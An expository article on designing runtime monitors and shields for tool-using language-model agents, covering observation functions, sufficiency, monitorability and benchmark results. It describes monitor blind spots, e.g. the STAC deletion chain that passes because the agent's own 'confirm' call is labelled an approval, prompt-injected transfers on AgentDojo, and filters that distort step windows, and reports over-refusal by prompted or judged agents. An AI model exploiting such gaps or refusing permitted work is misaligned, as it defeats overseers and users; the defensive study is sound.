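# Choosing What a Runtime Monitor Watches When an Agent's Behavior Is Open-Ended

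## What a runtime monitor does and why it needs an abstraction

In computer science, runtime verification means checking a single run of a system against a stated rule, either during the run or afterwards from a recording. A program called a runtime monitor reads the execution step by step and reports that the run has satisfied the rule whatever happens next, that it has broken the rule, or that the steps read so far don't settle the question.

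Model checking, an older relative of runtime monitoring, checks whether all possible runs of a system satisfy a rule, which requires an engineer to supply a model of the system. A monitor needs only the run it observes, so it works on black boxes, as Leucker and Schallhart point out in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (2008). However, it establishes nothing about runs that never took place. This limitation is worth accepting for systems built on a language model, because nobody has a usable model of everything a language model might write. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, recommends treating the language model as an opaque component and supervising its outputs from outside.

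### The agent loop and its trace

A language-model agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program executes any requested tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a message without a tool call.

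A trace is the ordered record of one such run, and each entry in it is an event. An event for a refund might hold the tool's name, the amount, a customer number, a sentence of justification and the time. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives every event an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and an open-ended set of data fields. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes user messages, the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results in the observable trace, but not the model's internal reasoning.

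### From a rule to a small automaton

Suppose a company lets an agent handle complaints under the rule "no refund before approval". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a stricter version that also requires an approval at some point and caps the refund at $42. The simpler rule is enough to show how a monitor works.

The rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows in some finite part of the run and nothing afterwards can undo it. Alpern and Schneider (1985) define this formally in *Defining Liveness*. If P is the set of infinite runs that satisfy the rule, P is a safety property when every run outside P has a finite prefix whose every continuation is also outside P. Paying a refund before approval is such a violation, since an approval the next day does not change the order of events. The rule "every refund is eventually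 followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because at any finite point the confirmation may still come. The distinction matters for prevention because a mechanism that only watches execution steps and halts the run can enforce only safety properties, as Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies*.

To check the refund rule, a monitor tests whether each event is an approval and whether it is a refund. These yes-or-no tests are called predicates. A predicate can also test the contents of a call, such as whether the amount is at most 42. The monitor feeds the answers to a finite automaton, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them based on these answers.

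This automaton has three states and starts in *waiting*. An event that is neither an approval nor a refund leaves it there. An approval moves it to *cleared*, and a refund moves it to *broken*. Neither *cleared* nor *broken* has an exit. Here it is on a trace of four events:

| Event | Approval? | Refund? | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | no | no | waiting | undecided |
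| Supervisor approves | yes | no | cleared | kept |
| Refund $30 | no | yes | cleared | kept |
| Message the customer | no | no | cleared | kept |

If the refund comes before the approval, the automaton enters *broken* at the second event and stays there. The verdict in the first row is "undecided" because neither event has occurred yet and the next one may break the rule, so "true" would be premature. Leucker and Schallhart discuss a rule of the same shape (nothing bad may happen before an initialization function has run) and argue that monitors with only two verdicts are misleading.

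Engineers rarely draw these automata by hand. They write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation that adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, and a standard algorithm does the rest. The refund rule becomes

¬refund W approval

where ¬ means "not" and W is "weak until": no refund until an approval comes, and none at all if it never comes. With n predicates an event turns into one of at most 2ⁿ combinations of answers, and the automaton reads one combination per event. Xiao and colleagues keep running totals, such as the number of calls so far, in counters outside the automaton, which is how the automaton stays finite even when the totals keep growing.

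A shield is a monitor that also blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. It can do this only where software holds a call back before it takes effect. At many other points, the monitor only receives notice of something already under way. Ferrando distinguishes between these two kinds of points.

If the agent requests a refund in the *waiting* state and the shield blocks it, it is unclear whether the run has broken the rule, because no money has moved. An automaton that reads attempts would go to *broken* and stay there, and a shield that blocks on every violation would then block every later refund, including properly approved ones. Ferrando avoids this with a gate that checks the current request against the effects that actually occurred, while an audit log keeps the failed attempt. Xiao and colleagues get a similar result by removing a rejected call from the trace that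 the automaton reads.

### What the automaton never receives

The refund automaton receives no amount, customer number or text because the observation function removes them first. This function maps the full trace to the reduced view that the monitor receives. Ferrando builds it in two steps. The first selects the fields of an event that the monitor may have, and the second translates those fields into the monitor's input, which here is a pair of yes-or-no answers. Either step may drop an event altogether.

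The reduced description is an abstraction in which many different concrete behaviors count as the same. The refund automaton, for example, does not distinguish a database lookup from a weather query, or a $30 refund from a $30,000 one.

Kekatos and colleagues give an example from STAC, a collection of recorded attacks in which harmless-looking tool calls add up to harm. One chain has four calls, `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. Their observation function discards the first two because they only read data, labels the third "approval" and the fourth "destructive action", and drops all arguments. This satisfies the rule that a destructive action needs an earlier approval, so the monitor raises no alarm and misses the attack. The "approval" was the agent's own call to a tool with "confirm" in its name. The automaton checked the rule correctly, but the observation function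 had already mislabeled the call.

### Why the behavior has no bound

A runtime monitor needs an abstraction because it has to return a verdict on calls that nobody has seen before. Tool arguments are often free text, and a field of 100 characters, using only lowercase letters and spaces, allows 27¹⁰⁰ values, about 10¹⁴³. No list of forbidden or permitted calls can cover that many.

Shell commands are harder to monitor. The shell tool in Codex takes a command as an argument, and that command can contain a whole program, which may delete files, open network connections or start other programs. The trace records all of this as one event. No algorithm can determine, for every possible program, what that program will do.

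Runs have no fixed length either. The loop continues until the model stops requesting tools, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the turn ends, the user can start another.

An agent can also produce the same effect in many ways. To recognize destructive tools by name alone, Kekatos and colleagues search for ten words: delete, remove, cancel, clear, wipe, drop, purge, erase, revoke and uninstall. Such a search misses destructive tools with uninformative names. Similarly, an agent could issue a refund through a refund tool, an ordinary bank transfer to the customer, store credit, or a shell command that edits the ledger. A predicate that tests for the refund tool catches only the first of these.

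The observation function sorts the many possible events into a few kinds, and the automaton reduces the many possible sequences of those kinds to a few states. If each event counts as an approval, a refund or neither, a run of 100 events still has 3¹⁰⁰ possible reduced traces, roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷. Three states are enough for all of them, because the automaton only has to track whether an approval came first, a refund came first, or neither has happened yet.

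This applies to any monitored system, not only language models. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues observe in *Introduction to Runtime Verification* that an event can be described in endless ways, and that a monitor works with a small set of descriptions that somebody found interesting. They treat choosing that set as part of writing the specification, because it determines which rules can be stated. The interesting events are fairly obvious for a traffic light, which is their example, but not for an agent with access to a shell and a mailbox.

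### Two banking runs

The clearest example of what goes wrong when a monitor watches the wrong things is a pair of runs that Kekatos and colleagues take from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether instructions planted in emails and other data can hijack an agent. In both runs, the agent makes the same three calls in the same order: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money.

In the legitimate run, the inbox holds an invoice from a supplier. The transaction lookup returns the customer's past transactions, which include the supplier's account number, and the money goes to that account. In the attacked run, the inbox holds a planted message telling the agent to "pay the March difference". The lookup returns the same history, but the money goes to the attacker's account, whose number appears only in the email.

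Suppose the rule is that money may go only to a payee already in the account history. A monitor that receives only call names gets the same input from both runs, so it must return the same verdict on both. If it flags them, it raises a false alarm on the supplier's payment, which follows the rule. If it passes them, it misses the run that breaks the rule. A more sophisticated automaton does not help, because the difference between the runs is lost before the automaton reads anything. Two runs like these form an indistinguishable pair, and an observation function is sufficient for a rule when it leaves no such pair.

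The monitor has to store the account numbers that the lookup returned until the transfer comes, then compare them with the account number in the final call. It needs both events to determine whether the customer has paid that account before.

Some mistakes come from the rule rather than the view. A first payment to an honest new supplier breaks this rule, so a monitor that flags it is applying the rule correctly, even if the flag annoys the customer. Preventing such flags requires a better rule.

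### What the designer has to decide

The designer first has to decide which events reach the monitor, because filtering events can change the meaning of a rule even when its text stays the same. In Ferrando's example, a rule requires an approval within the last six observations. If someone later filters out routine diagnostic events to save time, fewer observations are counted after the approval, and a stale approval passes as a fresh one. The designer also has to decide whether an event stands for an attempt or a completed action.

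The abstraction must also specify which fields each event carries. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield for agents that follow written company procedures, such as a travel manual that requires the agent to check the distance before it books. Its predicates include the origin and destination. Without those two fields, a distance check for Toronto to Chicago would allow a booking from Toronto to Montreal. The refund rule above has the same weakness, since one approval allows every later refund to anybody. More fields are not always better, though. If a trusted validator has already confirmed an approval, the monitor can use that confirmation alone, without handling the credential behind it.

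The memory a monitor needs is separate from the fields it reads. The refund automaton stores which of three states it is in, while the payee rule requires a set of account numbers that can grow without limit.

The last decision is how far to look ahead. Anand and colleagues count a tool call as safe only if the agent can still finish the task in compliance with the manual afterward. Suppose the company adds a second rule, that every accepted claim must end in a refund, and the agent permanently closes the approval request for an accepted claim. It has not yet broken either rule, but it can no longer keep both. To catch this, a shield needs information about which tools remain available and how the environment may respond to them. Anand and colleagues get this information by translating the manual into a game between the agent and its environment. The monitors Schneider analyzed receive only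 the steps already taken and, by his definition, cannot predict future steps from them.

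## When a reduced view is enough for a correct verdict

No monitor that receives only call names can separate the two banking runs, because both give it the same input. Ferrando turns this into a condition for any rule and any observation function. Let H be the set of finite runs that can occur in a given deployment, b(τ) the correct answer for a run τ, and obs the observation function. The answer may be a plain yes or no to "has this run broken the rule?", or one of the verdicts kept, broken and undecided. The observation function is sufficient when, for all runs τ and τ′ in H,

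obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

An exact monitor on the reduced view is a function b̂ from views to answers such that b(τ) = b̂(obs(τ)) for every run τ in H. Ferrando proves that such a monitor exists if and only if any two runs in H that look the same in the reduced view need the same answer.

### The proof, applied to the banking runs

Suppose an exact monitor exists. If two runs have the same view, the monitor gets the same input for both, so it returns the same answer. Because the monitor is exact, that answer is correct for both runs.

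If runs with the same view always have the same correct answer, the monitor can be a lookup table. For each view that can occur, the table records the correct answer for any one run that produces it. Every other run with that view has the same correct answer, so the table is right for every run in H.

The two banking runs violate this condition when the view holds only call names, so no monitor limited to that view can be exact for the payee rule. Suppose the designer adds one bit to each transfer, recording whether an earlier lookup returned the payee's account number. The two runs' views now end in "known" and "unknown". The payee rule depends only on this bit, so the view is sufficient, provided the bit is correct.

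Whether a reduced view is enough depends on the set H. If the bank's own software refused transfers to unfamiliar accounts, the attacked run could not occur, and call names alone would be enough. But that guarantee would no longer hold if someone gave the agent a second payment tool without the same check.

The verdicts a monitor has to distinguish also affect how much it must receive. No finite run can break the rule "a supervisor signs off at some point", because the signature may still come. If the monitor only has to report whether the rule has been broken, it can always answer "no" correctly without receiving any events. To distinguish "kept" from "undecided", it has to receive the signature.

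### What an indistinguishable pair forces

If 100 runs look identical to a monitor and 30 of them are unsafe, a deterministic monitor that decides from the view alone must return the same verdict for all 100. It either misses the 30 unsafe runs or blocks the 70 safe ones. Deciding each run by a fair coin flip doesn't help, because safe and unsafe runs are then equally likely to be blocked. On average, it misses 15 unsafe runs and blocks 35 safe ones.

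Whether to pass the class (the permissive choice) or block it (the conservative one) depends on the stakes. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, blocking is better when 30c exceeds 70, which means c is above roughly 2.3. That probably holds for a transfer to a thief and probably doesn't for a misplaced calendar entry. Either way, nobody learns which 30 runs were unsafe. Schneider similarly notes that a mechanism enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one but may forbid acceptable runs, and that the strictest policy forbids everything.

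Recorded agent runs show the same problem. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues applied rules that in practice reacted only to the type of action. The rules fired on 97.4% of the successful attacks, but also on 79.2% of the legitimate runs, because making payments is a banking agent's normal job.

A monitor can also return "undecided". Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines a monitor that observes only part of a run and reports "true" only if every run compatible with its observations satisfies the rule, and "false" only if none does. Otherwise it reports "undecided", as it would for all 100 runs above. Its "true" and "false" verdicts are therefore trustworthy, and *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) proves two results about verdicts that carry over from a monitor with a limited view to one with a full view. But if a payment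 is waiting, some software still has to release it or hold it. Engineers call the permissive choice, releasing it, "fail-open" and the conservative choice, holding it, "fail-closed".

Ferrando produced both kinds of error in a small experiment. An agent could send a report about an incident only after an approval for that same incident. The approvals passed through LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, and the reports through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and tools. The test contained eight report requests, six unsafe and two safe. A second monitor, which checked each report's text and destination, stayed the same throughout. Only the view of the approval monitor changed:

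| What the approval monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and reports, with incident numbers | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without incident numbers | 1 | 0 |
| Reports only | 0 | 2 |

Without incident numbers, an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looks the same as an approval and a report for A, so the wrong report went out. When the view included only reports, the monitor received no approvals and blocked both legitimate reports. Eight hand-built requests don't measure how often such errors occur in practice, but in these tests changing the view alone was enough to cause them.

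### Dropped events change what "recent" means

A filter can make two runs that need different verdicts look the same, even if it keeps every important event. Suppose that, under Ferrando's six-observation limit on approvals, the approval is event 1 and a repair request is event 8. The approval is seven steps old, so the monitor should reject the request. If a filter removes three diagnostics between them, the approval appears to be four steps old and the request passes. In another run, the approval really is four steps old and the request should pass, but the monitor can't distinguish that run from the filtered version of the first.

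One remedy is to replace a removed event with a blank instead of deleting it. Bollig separates these two kinds of observation and gives an example in which the choice determines whether an observer can detect a fault. A healthy system shows the signal p at every step. In a faulty system, a hidden error occurs at one step and no p appears. An observer who receives a blank for that step can detect the error, but if the step is deleted from the record, both systems show an unbroken row of p's. Blanks preserve only the number of steps, so checking a rule about hours also requires timestamps.

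By Schneider's test, a filter can safely delete an event that wouldn't change the automaton's state. Order lookups never change the refund automaton's state, so the filter can delete them. A monitor that counts steps changes state on every event, so it needs all of them. The approval rule of Kekatos and colleagues accepts an approval from any point in the past, so their removal of read-only calls doesn't affect it. If they added a six-step limit to the rule, removing those calls would no longer be safe. Schneider also warns that a program can subvert the monitor by corrupting the filter.

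### The coarsest sufficient view

How much can a designer throw away? The answer comes from comparing histories by their futures. Call two histories h and h′ equivalent if, for every continuation z,

b(hz) = b(h′z).

Equivalent histories must also have the same verdict now, because the empty continuation counts. For the refund rule, this relation yields three classes, one for each state of the automaton. A history with one approval is in the same class as a history with one approval and forty refunds, because no continuation can make their verdicts differ.

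A sufficient view can be finer than this equivalence but not coarser, at least when the observation function works event by event and any continuation can follow either history. If h and h′ look the same, then hz and h′z also look the same for any continuation z. If the view is sufficient, hz and h′z must then have the same verdict for every z, so h and h′ are equivalent.

The classes correspond to the states of the smallest deterministic monitor. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart construct a monitor from a linear temporal logic formula, and standard minimization then yields a unique smallest monitor. When they tried this on a collection of commonly used specifications, almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

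The payee rule requires the monitor to track more. Two histories that haven't broken the rule are equivalent only if their lookups have returned the same set of account numbers, because a transfer to an account in just one of the sets would be allowed after one history and break the rule after the other. With just 20 possible accounts there are 2²⁰ sets, which gives 1,048,576 classes, plus one for runs that have already broken the rule. With no limit on accounts there are infinitely many classes, so no finite automaton can check the rule.

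Each additional rule can split the classes further, so two rules with three and five classes may need as many as fifteen together. Running a separate monitor for each rule is often simpler, because monitors that work side by side enforce the combination of their rules, as Schneider showed. Ferrando tried this with one monitor for approvals and recent backups and another for the contents and destinations of reports. Each monitor only needed a view sufficient for its own rule. In a test of 34 tool decisions, six of them unsafe, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but the pair stopped all six without blocking a safe one.

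### Verdicts that may never come

A monitor can receive every event in full and still be unable to reach a verdict. The earlier rule "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property, meaning that every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) restates a classic result that every rule about single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. An example is "no refund before approval, and every refund eventually confirmed".

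Bollig credits Pnueli and Zaks with the definition that a rule is monitorable if every finite run has some finite continuation that settles the verdict as "true" or "false". A verdict is therefore still possible whatever has happened in the run so far.

| Rule | Safety property? | Monitorable? | Verdict a monitor can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund before approval | yes | yes | true or false |
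| A supervisor signs off at some point | no | yes | true |
| A supervisor signs off at some point, or the agent only ever reads files | no | yes | true |
| Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation | no | no | none |

The sign-off rule is a co-safety property, because a finite part of the run is enough to prove that the run satisfies it. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, and so are some others, such as the read-only rule in the third row. The confirmation rule is unmonitorable, because a monitor would report "undecided" forever. According to *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020), Bauer and colleagues found that 44% of the formulas they considered were unmonitorable. The usual fix is to add a deadline. "Every refund is confirmed within ten further calls" is a safety property, so a monitor can report a violation at the tenth call.

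Monitorability also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch every violation. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* discusses the rule "failure never occurs, and success eventually does". The rule is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, because a failure is always possible and would prove a violation. But a run that neither fails nor succeeds breaks the rule without the monitor ever reaching a verdict. Schneider's stricter definition excludes the rule, and a designer who needs every violation caught should use that definition.

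These definitions assume that the monitor receives everything. Bollig extends monitorability to observers with partial sight, for whom even a safety property can become unmonitorable. If the monitor for the payee rule sees only call names, any transfer after a lookup might go to a known payee or to a thief, so no sequence of call names ever settles the verdict. The monitor reports the same "undecided" when the supervisor hasn't signed yet, but waiting can resolve only that case.

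In some systems, hidden events become visible later. Bollig compares systems in which an error is invisible when it occurs. In one, a visible signal always comes two steps after the error. In another, the signal is certain to come but may take arbitrarily long. In a third, it never comes. A delayed signal, such as a mismatch when the accountant reconciles the ledger, could be enough for a company that audits its agent at the end of the month. It would be too late for a shield, which has to block a payment before the money leaves.

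### Controllers with partial sight

Preventing violations requires more than recognizing them. Schneider showed that a mechanism that watches a run and halts it can enforce only safety properties. This result rests on three constraints. The mechanism must judge each run without reference to other runs. It can't let a violation pass because later steps might repair it, since the run may end first. And if it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

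The converse is false, because some safety properties can't be enforced by any such mechanism. "No customer waits more than 24 hours for a reply" is a safety property, because the violation shows when the 24 hours are up. Halting the agent can't prevent this violation, because time keeps passing. Schneider gives the similar example of a limit on how long a user may be denied a resource, and observes that it becomes enforceable if the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds. Basin and colleagues (2012) account for this difference in their theory by distinguishing actions that a mechanism can prevent from actions that it can only observe. Ferrando's guarantee of prevention likewise holds only if every effect passes through a gate that can block it.

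The sufficiency proof shows that a correct function from views to verdicts exists, but a program may be unable to compute it. Schneider therefore requires the tests on an automaton's transitions to be computable. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, later corrected parts of the earlier account of what execution monitors can enforce. For an agent with a shell, the full text of a command and all its inputs may determine whether the command will ever delete the ledger. A view containing them is then sufficient, but no algorithm can work out the answer in every case.

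Control engineers had already studied partial observation in the 1980s, in a field called supervisory control, where a controller switches a machine's events on and off. Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988) specifies which events a controller can disable and which it receives. A controller that permits exactly a given set of behaviors exists if and only if that set is controllable and observable. The set is controllable if no event that the controller can't disable leads out of it. It is observable if, whenever two permitted histories look the same to the controller, no possible next event is permitted after one and forbidden after the other.

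Ferrando's incident example fails this test if the view omits incident numbers. An approval for incident A then looks identical to an approval for incident B, but a report on B is permitted only after the approval for B.

Observability is close to sufficiency, but it compares only histories that are still within the rules, because the controller prevents the rest. A shield can therefore sometimes work with less information than a monitor that only reports. For example, the refund monitor needs a state for runs in which a refund came before the approval. A shield that blocks such refunds never reaches that state, so it needs only *waiting* and *cleared*.

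When the permitted behavior isn't observable, the designer has to give some of it up, and there may be no best way to do so. In the incident example, the designer could forbid reports on B. Alternatively, the designer could send all of A's approvals through another workflow, so that any approval the controller receives must be for B, and then permit the report. Either restriction works, but lifting both brings the ambiguity back. Combining two observable sets of permitted behavior can produce a set that isn't observable, so a largest observable set may not exist. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) proposes a stronger condition that is preserved when sets are combined. A largest set that meets this condition always exists, but the condition rules out some behavior that ordinary observability would allow.

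### Rules about sets of runs

The rules discussed so far are ones that a single run either keeps or breaks, but some important rules can't be judged from one run. Suppose an agent in a personnel department reads an employee's medical file and then writes to a colleague, "Let's move the meeting to Thursday." Whether the message leaked anything from the file depends on what the agent would have written if the file had said something else. Even a complete trace, with every argument and tool result, doesn't include that information.

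Clarkson and Schneider call such rules hyperproperties. An ordinary rule specifies which runs are acceptable, while a hyperproperty specifies which systems are acceptable, where a system is a set of runs. Their standard example is noninterference, which requires that removing everything done by users with access to secrets would not change what other users observe. Another example is a limit on the mean response time across all runs. One very slow run doesn't break that limit if enough of the others are fast.

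They also describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among them. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that they must not depend on the secret. Removing some of its runs can leave a system that always outputs the secret bit. That system leaks the secret, even though every remaining run was acceptable before. With an ordinary rule, removing runs never creates a violation.

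Some hyperproperties need only a few runs to refute. One version of non-leakage requires that any two runs with the same public starting point look the same to a public observer, so a single pair that differs is a violation. Clarkson and Schneider show that when k finite runs are always enough to expose a violation, the rule is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. An engineer could test the personnel agent this way by running it twice with different medical files. The result would be hard to interpret, however, because a language model's sampled wording often changes between runs even when the file stays the same. Versions of non-leakage that tolerate this variation tend to require that certain other runs be possible. No finite set of runs can prove a violation of that requirement, because the missing run might still occur.

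In practice, a monitor for a single run enforces a stricter substitute, such as Schneider's example, "send no messages after reading a file". A two-state automaton can check this safety property, and if messages are the only way for the file's contents to get out, enforcing it prevents a leak. It also blocks harmless messages, such as the note about Thursday. This is the same conservative choice as in the 100 runs, and labels that follow data through the run can make it more precise.

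Leakage matters for the monitor too, because it also receives the company's data. Bollig studies this as opacity, the requirement that an observer can never infer that a secret event has occurred. For this purpose, the designer wants an indistinguishable pair. A good view for the refund rule shows the monitor whether an approval came before the refund, but doesn't let it distinguish the customer's complaint from any other.

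A reduced view is sufficient if any two runs with equal views have the same correct verdict. Showing that a view is insufficient therefore takes two finite runs with equal views and different correct verdicts. A team that reviews its monitor's decisions one at a time may find mistakes, but it can't tell whether a better automaton using the same view would have avoided them. If the team finds another run with the same view and the opposite correct verdict, it knows that no automaton using that view could have judged both correctly. The pair also points to the missing feature.

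## Turning tool calls into typed events

The refund automaton reads answers such as "refund: yes", but an agent produces text. The mislabeled approval in the STAC attack showed that the software that converts the text into these answers matters as much as the automaton.

Suppose an agent working through a shell requests the command `refund-cli issue --order 8841 --amount 50`. The stricter rule applies, which caps refunds at $42, and no approval has come. Five steps turn the command into input the automaton can read.

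| Step | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Holds the call before it runs | The raw text of the command |
| Parse | Splits the text by the shell's grammar | Program `refund-cli`, subcommand `issue`, two options |
| Assign a type | Looks up the program and subcommand | "refund" |
| Extract arguments | Gives each value a name | order = 8841, amount = 50 |
| Evaluate predicates | Runs the yes-or-no tests | approval: no; refund: yes; amount at most 42: no |

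The automaton gets only the three answers in the last row, and each earlier step can fail separately. If the agent saves the command in a file and runs the file, the parser finds the file name but not the refund. If the lookup table has no entry for `refund-cli`, the call has no type, and someone must have decided beforehand whether the monitor allows untyped calls. If the tool counts in cents, the monitor raises a false alarm over a fifty-cent refund.

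Some of this guesswork goes away when tools declare the names and types of their arguments. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes a framework in which engineers write rules over these declared signatures, with values taken from the recorded call and its response. A shell tool declares only one argument, the command, so the monitor still has to parse the command and assign types to its parts.

### Rules on a single call

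The simplest designs test each call as it comes. Kekatos and colleagues describe a per-call guardrail as a predicate evaluated on the pending tool call, and Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, offer a small language for writing such rules. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user may also have a new colleague called Bob. The rule has three parts:

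- The trigger is `Transfer`, the type of event that activates the rule.
- The check is `!is_to_family_member`, where the exclamation mark means "not".
- The enforcement is `user_inspection`, which pauses the agent and asks the user.

AgentSpec runs inside LangChain, a framework for building agents. It hooks into the function that runs each turn of the agent loop and can intervene before an action, after the action's result arrives, or when the agent finishes. For many tools, defining the event type takes little extra work because the framework already names the tool. A rule's predicates are ordinary Python functions, and the rule applies when all of them return true.

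Most of the difficulty is in those functions. The code-writing agent in the tests acts through a Python interpreter, so all its actions have the type `PythonREPL` and the predicates have to classify each one from the program's text. One rule flags a program that requests a page from a site outside an approved list and also writes something out. The rule doesn't check whether the output is the fetched page, so it would also flag a program that fetches an unlisted page, discards it and prints "done". Wang and colleagues accept this as a first safeguard and note that data-flow analysis would make it more accurate.

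They tried the rules on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 25 kinds of risky programming request and 30 requests of each kind. Their figures add up to 422 attempts by the agent to run code, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. Human reviewers let 58 of the flagged programs through as harmless, including all 24 in the "unsafe deserialization" category. Unpacking serialized data is dangerous when an attacker supplies the data, but the script in the example they describe unpacked a constant from its own code. The predicate correctly detected the unpacking but didn't account for where the data came from.

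A household robot was easier, because its actions already have names such as "pick" and "pour". One rule stops the robot from pouring onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet. With the rules enforced, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions, while its completion rate on safe ones fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, one of them banned pouring altogether, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant. For the code agent, o1's rules caught 87.26% of the risky cases, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples o1 was given.

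Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average. The language has no operators for "before" or "until". Its predicate functions can receive the run so far, so an engineer could write one that checks "no refund before approval", but the rule would then be in the function's code rather than expressed in the language.

### A vocabulary fixed in advance

ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' system, keeps the tests separate from the temporal rule. Engineers choose the tests from a catalog of about twenty kinds of predicate. `Call(T)` is true when the agent invokes tool T, and `ArgHas(T, f, p)` is true when argument f of that tool matches the text pattern p. `Match(f, k)` compares a field with a stored fact, such as the caller's identity. Other predicates compare a number with a limit, such as the value of an argument (`Num(T, f)`) or the number of calls to a tool so far (`Cnt(T)`).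 None of the predicates requires a language model while the agent is running.

Fixing the predicates is what makes an infinite set of calls manageable. The refund rule with a cap needs three:

Call(approve), Call(refund), Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42.

There are infinitely many possible refund records, but each gives one of 2³ = 8 combinations of answers. These eight combinations are the automaton's alphabet.

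The automaton also receives only yes-or-no answers from the counters outside it. For the rule "at most two transfers", as the count goes 1, 2, 3, the predicate Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2 gives "yes, yes, no". The automaton's alphabet is finite, but the monitor as a whole may still need unbounded memory, because the code that evaluates the predicates has to store the counts. If that code miscounts, the monitor's verdict can be wrong even when the automaton is correct. Xiao and colleagues assume that the agent framework reports events faithfully and don't address attacks on that channel.

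ContrAgent counts each agent action as one step in the trace and adds the tool's reply to the same record when it arrives, so "next" means the agent's next action, not the reply. The monitor can evaluate predicates about a call's arguments before the tool runs, but it must wait for the reply to evaluate predicates about the result. ContrAgent can withhold a bad result from the agent, but this doesn't undo whatever the tool did to produce it.

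Each rule is a contract that pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid authorization, and the guarantee might be that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. ContrAgent checks the assumption and the guarantee with separate automata, so an operator can tell a faulty policy service from an agent that ignored a correct answer.

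Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, which checks whether agents follow written procedures in seven areas of customer service, such as banking and healthcare. They ran 40 tasks per area with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedures permit some of the tasks and forbid others.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
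| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting and judging made the agent safer mostly by making it refuse more. The effect grew with the length of the procedure, and with ten or more conditions the prompted agent completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. On a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompting blocked just 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The completion rate with ContrAgent fell to 68%, since a monitor can't make a weak agent more capable.

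SOPBench suits this design unusually well because it supplies every procedure as a tree of explicit conditions that Xiao and colleagues could compile into contracts, whereas most companies have a manual written in prose.

The contracts did worse when tested on replays of recorded runs, catching 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs from 23 models. To test whether misread events explained the misses, Xiao and colleagues gave the monitor the true value of its most influential predicate, whether the goal action had succeeded. Detection rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover. The predicates in this benchmark check facts that are explicit in the record, such as whether a tool ran and returned success, so events were easy to read and detection was limited by the choice of what to test for.

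### What ContrAgent missed on AgentDojo

The tests on AgentDojo were harder because the same call can be legitimate or hijacked. ContrAgent marks a value as untrusted if it appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's message. It then blocks any call with side effects whose target is untrusted and not in the task's set of legitimate targets. In replays of recorded runs from 22 models, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false alarms on 0.8% of legitimate runs.

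However, the set of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which list the side effects each task should have. The monitor therefore had some of the correct answers, though no information about the attacks. A company would have to get the set from another source, such as an address book or a question to the user, which would be less complete. The 5.3% figure therefore shows what the rule can do with a good list, not how it would perform in a deployed system.

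On GPT-4o alone, the attack success rate fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of the tasks that contained no injected text, compared with 72.6% undefended. A classifier that looks for injected text stopped slightly more attacks (7.95% succeeded), but the agent completed only 41.9% of its tasks. Xiao and colleagues also built a version with contracts mined from the recorded attacks. It let through 1.7% of attacks across all the models, but they tested it on those same attacks and present it only as a diagnostic.

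In 82% of the attacks that got past the main version, the agent made no malicious tool call. The planted text instead led it to abandon its task, for example, or to repeat the attacker's message in its reply. A monitor of tool calls has nothing to block in these cases, and judging the reply requires features that depend on meaning. The cases ContrAgent missed on R-Judge, a benchmark of risky agent transcripts, also require such features.

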